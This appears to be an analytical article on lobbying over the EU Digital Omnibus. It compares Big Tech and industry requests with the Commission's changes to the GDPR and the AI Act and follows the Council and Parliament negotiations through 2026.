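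Support from member states explains the GDPR changes less well than it explains the delay. Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR* reports that Finland was ready to discuss adjustments but considered the law still relevant, and that Sweden wanted only highly targeted changes. Germany's wishes can explain the limit on access requests, but governments did not generally demand that the Commission reopen the law.

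Influence may also have run from the Commission to the companies. The Commission had announced which subjects the package would cover, and CCIA Europe arranged the first part of its submission around them. Companies with good contacts may have asked for changes that they knew officials already favoured. The lobby papers would then match the Commission's text even if the Commission had not changed its mind. This explanation is less likely for the delay, which AmCham EU had requested in July.

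### Demands the Commission did not meet

The groups picked changes that the Commission had proposed and then looked for companies that had wanted them. This method finds successes and leaves out failures, so "seven out of eight" is not a success rate. A fairer test is to start from a lobby paper and see what became of each request. These are the five AI Act requests in Google's October 2025 submission:

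| Google's request | The Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Raise the computing threshold for models with "systemic risk" from 10^25 to 10^26 operations | No change |
| Start the transparency duties at least six months after the final code of practice | More time for one duty, marking AI output, and only for systems already on the market |
| Apply EU copyright duties only to activities that EU copyright law governs | No change |
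| Speed up the guidelines on high-risk systems or defer the deadline, and accept companies' documented self-assessments made in good faith | High-risk duties deferred, but no rule on accepting self-assessments |
| Allow the use of sensitive data against bias in all AI systems and models | Adopted, with conditions |

Google got one request in full, two in part and two not at all. The threshold matters to the largest developers because the AI Act places extra duties on models that exceed it. CCIA Europe criticised the Commission on 19 November for leaving both the threshold and the copyright wording unchanged.

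Meta did worse on its main demands. The Commission did not pause the whole Act or remove the rules for general-purpose models, but it moved some supervision to the AI Office, which partly meets Meta's demand for unified enforcement.

A count like this gives a minor clarification the same weight as a delay of more than a year. It also doesn't reflect that companies may ask for more than they expect to get. Meta had asked for a pause of the entire Act, but it could have regarded a delay of the high-risk duties as a good result.

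Some unmet demands may also return. Google and CCIA Europe wanted changes to the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, and to the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. The Commission's consultation did not include these laws, and Google suggested dealing with them in later omnibus packages. DigitalEurope wanted data sharing under the Data Act to be voluntary by default, and complained that the package left the main obligations in place. The Commission has said that further changes may follow a wider review of EU digital law.

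### The replies from industry

DigitalEurope (2026) told the groups in a reply on 23 February that Big Tech is only a small part of its membership, which consists of 43 national associations and 120 companies from sectors such as manufacturing, healthcare and energy. It said each member has one vote and all corporate members pay the same fee. It also said the groups had focused on selected companies and, on that basis, selectively attributed positions to the association.

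The groups say that the five companies they chiefly mean by Big Tech are all members of DigitalEurope. If so, those companies have five of its 163 votes, or about 3%, which is a fair objection to treating every DigitalEurope position as Big Tech's own. However, votes do not fully measure influence within an association, because large companies can assign more staff to drafting its positions.

DigitalEurope did not identify any misquotation. A week earlier, it had written that the data omnibus "broadly takes up" its two GDPR recommendations, on legitimate interest and on data in which codes replace names. It therefore disagrees with the groups more about whose demands these were and whether they weaken people's rights than about whether the texts match.

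Google, Meta, Microsoft and Dot Europe did not answer the Business and Human Rights Centre, and CCIA Europe declined to comment. Their silence is not an admission, but it remains unclear what Google discussed with the German government after sending its paper in August 2025.

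## Reactions to the proposal and what Parliament and the Council decided

Civil society groups, trade unions and consumer organisations opposed the Digital Omnibus from the start. Duffy cites an open letter from November 2025 in which 127 organisations sharply criticised the plans. In *Commission’s Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025), published on the day of the proposal, the digital rights network EDRi accused the Commission of giving industry privileged access and sidelining civil society. It welcomed only the plan for browsers to automatically pass on a user's refusal of tracking. EDRi also complained that the delay of the high-risk duties had no clear timeline, although the proposal set final dates.

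Much later, in November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported on its page *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study had found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, had defended their rights at work by requesting copies of their data. The Commission wants to let companies refuse such requests in cases of abuse.

### The adopted AI omnibus

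Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the AI omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for sensitive uses would have begun. That deadline probably helps explain why lawmakers finished the AI omnibus so much sooner than the data omnibus.

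| Contested change | Industry demand | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of high-risk duties | Start 12 months after standards (DigitalEurope) or after standards, codes or guidance (CCIA Europe) | Start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms adequate support, with final dates | Fixed start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
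| Registration of exempted systems | Abolish all registration (DigitalEurope) or exempt these systems (Dot Europe) | Abolish it for these systems | Registration kept |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Allow it for all AI systems and models (Google) | Allow it where "necessary", under six conditions | Allowed for all AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary |

Lawmakers fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed and dropped the link to standards that the companies' associations had asked for. Companies therefore get the longest delay the proposal would have allowed, even if the standards are ready sooner. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties for sensitive uses will start anyway.

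The Council restored the registration duty in its negotiating position, and the duty remained after the talks with Parliament. Providers must therefore still enter exempted systems in the EU database.

The result on sensitive data is closer to what Google wanted. Developers of all kinds of AI can now use such data to look for bias, but the stricter threshold, which was also in the original AI Act, requires them to show more than that the data would be useful.

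Parliament and the Council also added a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers AI "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply in December 2026.

EDRi still regarded the outcome as a defeat. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* (EDRi, 2026) objects that the EU reopened the AI Act before many of its safeguards had started to apply. It warns that powerful companies will learn to wait until a law takes effect, call it too difficult and ask for a shortcut. The delay supports this argument better than the other two changes do, because lawmakers largely reversed one and tightened the other.

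### The data omnibus under two presidencies

Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each. The government in charge chairs the negotiations and drafts the compromise texts. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026, and Ireland took over in July.

In its compromise text of 20 February, published by the Council of the EU, Cyprus made the first retreat from the Commission's proposal by dropping the narrower definition of personal data. France and Poland welcomed this in their comments, collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), although Poland remained open to dealing with the problem in another way. The national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed the new definition.

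In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the removal of several of the "most dangerous changes" but called on Parliament and the Council to reject the whole package. The rules on AI development and on access to people's devices were still undecided.

In June, member states also removed the clause on AI training from the main text, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). At the end of that month, however, a group of governments led by Germany and Poland had enough votes to block the compromise. Both countries wanted more changes to data protection law, so they probably blocked it because it loosened the rules too little.

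Ireland then put the AI clause back. The privacy organisation noyb obtained the Irish draft and published it on 21 September. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real personal data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark were pushing for further changes.

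Germany pushed hardest, and in late September it stopped a vote and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" processors. Even some of Germany's allies did not support the exemption.

### What the Council agreed in October

The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Irish foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

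The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition only appears unchanged and that the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. Under the Irish draft of early October, coded data could still count as non-personal for some recipients, and Rudl says the final deal on data protection matches that draft. DigitalEurope may therefore get part of the effect it wanted from changing the definition, even though the definition was kept.

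The new Article 88bis would let companies develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of their legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Sources disagree about how much this would change. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that AI providers often rely on this legal basis already, although its use is contested, so the article would settle the matter in their favour. *AI* (noyb, 2026) calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use chats and social media posts from decades ago, including those of people who have never been customers of an AI company.

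Vranken's claim that Ireland went further than the Commission is correct on one safeguard, the right to object. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, which DigitalEurope had wanted to remove. The Council's article instead refers to the GDPR's existing right to object, which, as noyb notes, applies only in specific cases.

Industry also gained from the Council's decision to drop the automatic browser signals, the only part of the package that EDRi had welcomed. Germany and France had warned that the signals could harm the European economy, and Google and DigitalEurope had also opposed them. The Council would keep the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and exempt more uses from consent, such as audience measurement and device security. After a user answers a consent request, websites would have to wait four months before asking again, compared with at least six months in the Commission's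 proposal.

The Council also rejected the single EU portal for reporting security incidents and preferred national ones, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### The groups' October study and Meta's correspondence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their follow-up a week later, on 28 October 2026. They argue that a Big Tech lobbying campaign, with German and Irish support, changed the Council's position after the Cypriot retreat. Their new evidence includes an unpublished email that Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, sent to a Danish official in March 2026. Ruby had heard that the Council was about to withdraw some of the Commission's proposals and asked whether the official had time to discuss it.

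The email shows who approached whom, when and about what, which budgets and text comparisons do not. It also shows Meta lobbying a national government in response to a specific development in the negotiations.

The email is weaker evidence of influence. The Cypriot text had leaked in February, so Ruby may not have needed a source inside the Council. The email does not show whether the official agreed to talk or whether Denmark changed its position afterwards. Denmark already wanted to loosen the rules, so Meta may have been contacting an ally.

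Meta's correspondence with the Irish government is more revealing because it contains an explicit request to the government that restored the AI clause as holder of the presidency. Meta privately urged Ireland to lead a pushback against EU data protection law, according to an Irish Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *U.S. Tech Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Against E.U. Regulations*. Meta wrote that the rules "require a fundamental overhaul".

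Ireland also had economic reasons to listen. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies operate there, and two companies, thought to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of its corporate tax in 2024. In July, more than 50 academics called on Ireland to step aside from digital and tax negotiations during its presidency. Three weeks before the groups' study came out, a spokesperson for the presidency told The Brussels Times that it was working to cut burdens on businesses "while fully upholding data privacy". The spokesperson declined to say whether Ireland was acting as an honest broker.

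As Council president, Ireland could choose which compromise to put forward, but it could not adopt a position without the support of most governments. Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda is Really Set*, compares the role to chairing a board meeting. Only Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text.

Germany's vote against the package was not a vote against AI training, so it is compatible with the accounts of the groups and noyb, which both say that the Council acted with German support. Germany informally backed the AI clause, but it wanted a prior impact assessment and looser cookie rules, and had just asked for wider exemptions from the GDPR.

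As earlier evidence of German sympathies, the groups cite a September 2025 speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praising OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Wildberger promised to give AI the training data it needs while respecting authors. Germany presented its proposals on the GDPR a month later. The speech shows that the minister openly shared the industry's aim, but not that OpenAI persuaded him.

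The groups are right that Ireland restored the AI clause and that the Council weakened one of the clause's safeguards. But their claim that member states brought back many of the problematic proposals overstates the reversal, because member states did not bring back the most contested one, the new definition of personal data.

### Industry's complaint that the Council did too little

Business groups saw the Council's retreat as a failure. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. On 11 June, Truth on the Market made a similar criticism from a market-oriented perspective, objecting that the Council was cutting changes from the law itself and putting more into the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start. This would leave interpretation to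 the regulators whose strict readings had, in its view, made reform necessary.

That criticism concerned the text before Ireland restored the AI clause, so it does not show that companies were unhappy with the October position. Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies from various sectors, and many found the EU's simplification programme as a whole too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

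### Parliament and the dispute over Aura Salla

Parliament has not yet settled its position on the data omnibus. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility, and each has its own rapporteur. The industry committee's rapporteur is Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party who was Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023.

On 25 February 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and five other organisations asked the committee to withdraw Salla's appointment. In their letter, published in *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), they argued that Salla had lobbied the EU for Meta on privacy rules and would now help to rewrite those rules. They also pointed out that she had met Meta in September 2024 and January 2025, and that many of her former colleagues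 still lobbied members of Parliament.

The signatories' most concrete accusation is that Salla did not mention her work for Meta when she had to declare potential conflicts of interest on taking the role. They added that she had earlier failed to declare shares in a defence company, which she sold after press reports in April 2025. Her career at Meta was public knowledge, but the declaration is meant to make members acknowledge such conflicts themselves.

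Salla told The Brussels Times after her appointment that she wanted clear and workable rules that support competitiveness "while continuing to protect European people's rights". The newspaper's *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules* reports that the European People's Party declined to comment and Meta did not answer. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green, called the appointment "unacceptable". The Belgian centrist Yvan Verougstraete thought it required extra vigilance but said Salla's knowledge of the platforms' methods could be an asset.

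Salla kept the role. She shares the negotiations with Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, and the two represent the split between right and left in Parliament. Kaljurand said in autumn 2026 that for her there were "no compromises on data protection". Salla called for a "real deregulation agenda" and argued that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it let them use data. She accused the Social Democrats of not wanting to change the GDPR at all.

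These views partly suit Meta, but Salla has also said that American companies should have to pay for European data and that it would be even better if the data stayed with European firms. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that she simply represents her former employer.

By early October, other members had tabled more than 1,500 amendments to the two rapporteurs' first draft. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses over 1,000 that concern the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating the final text with the Council only after that.
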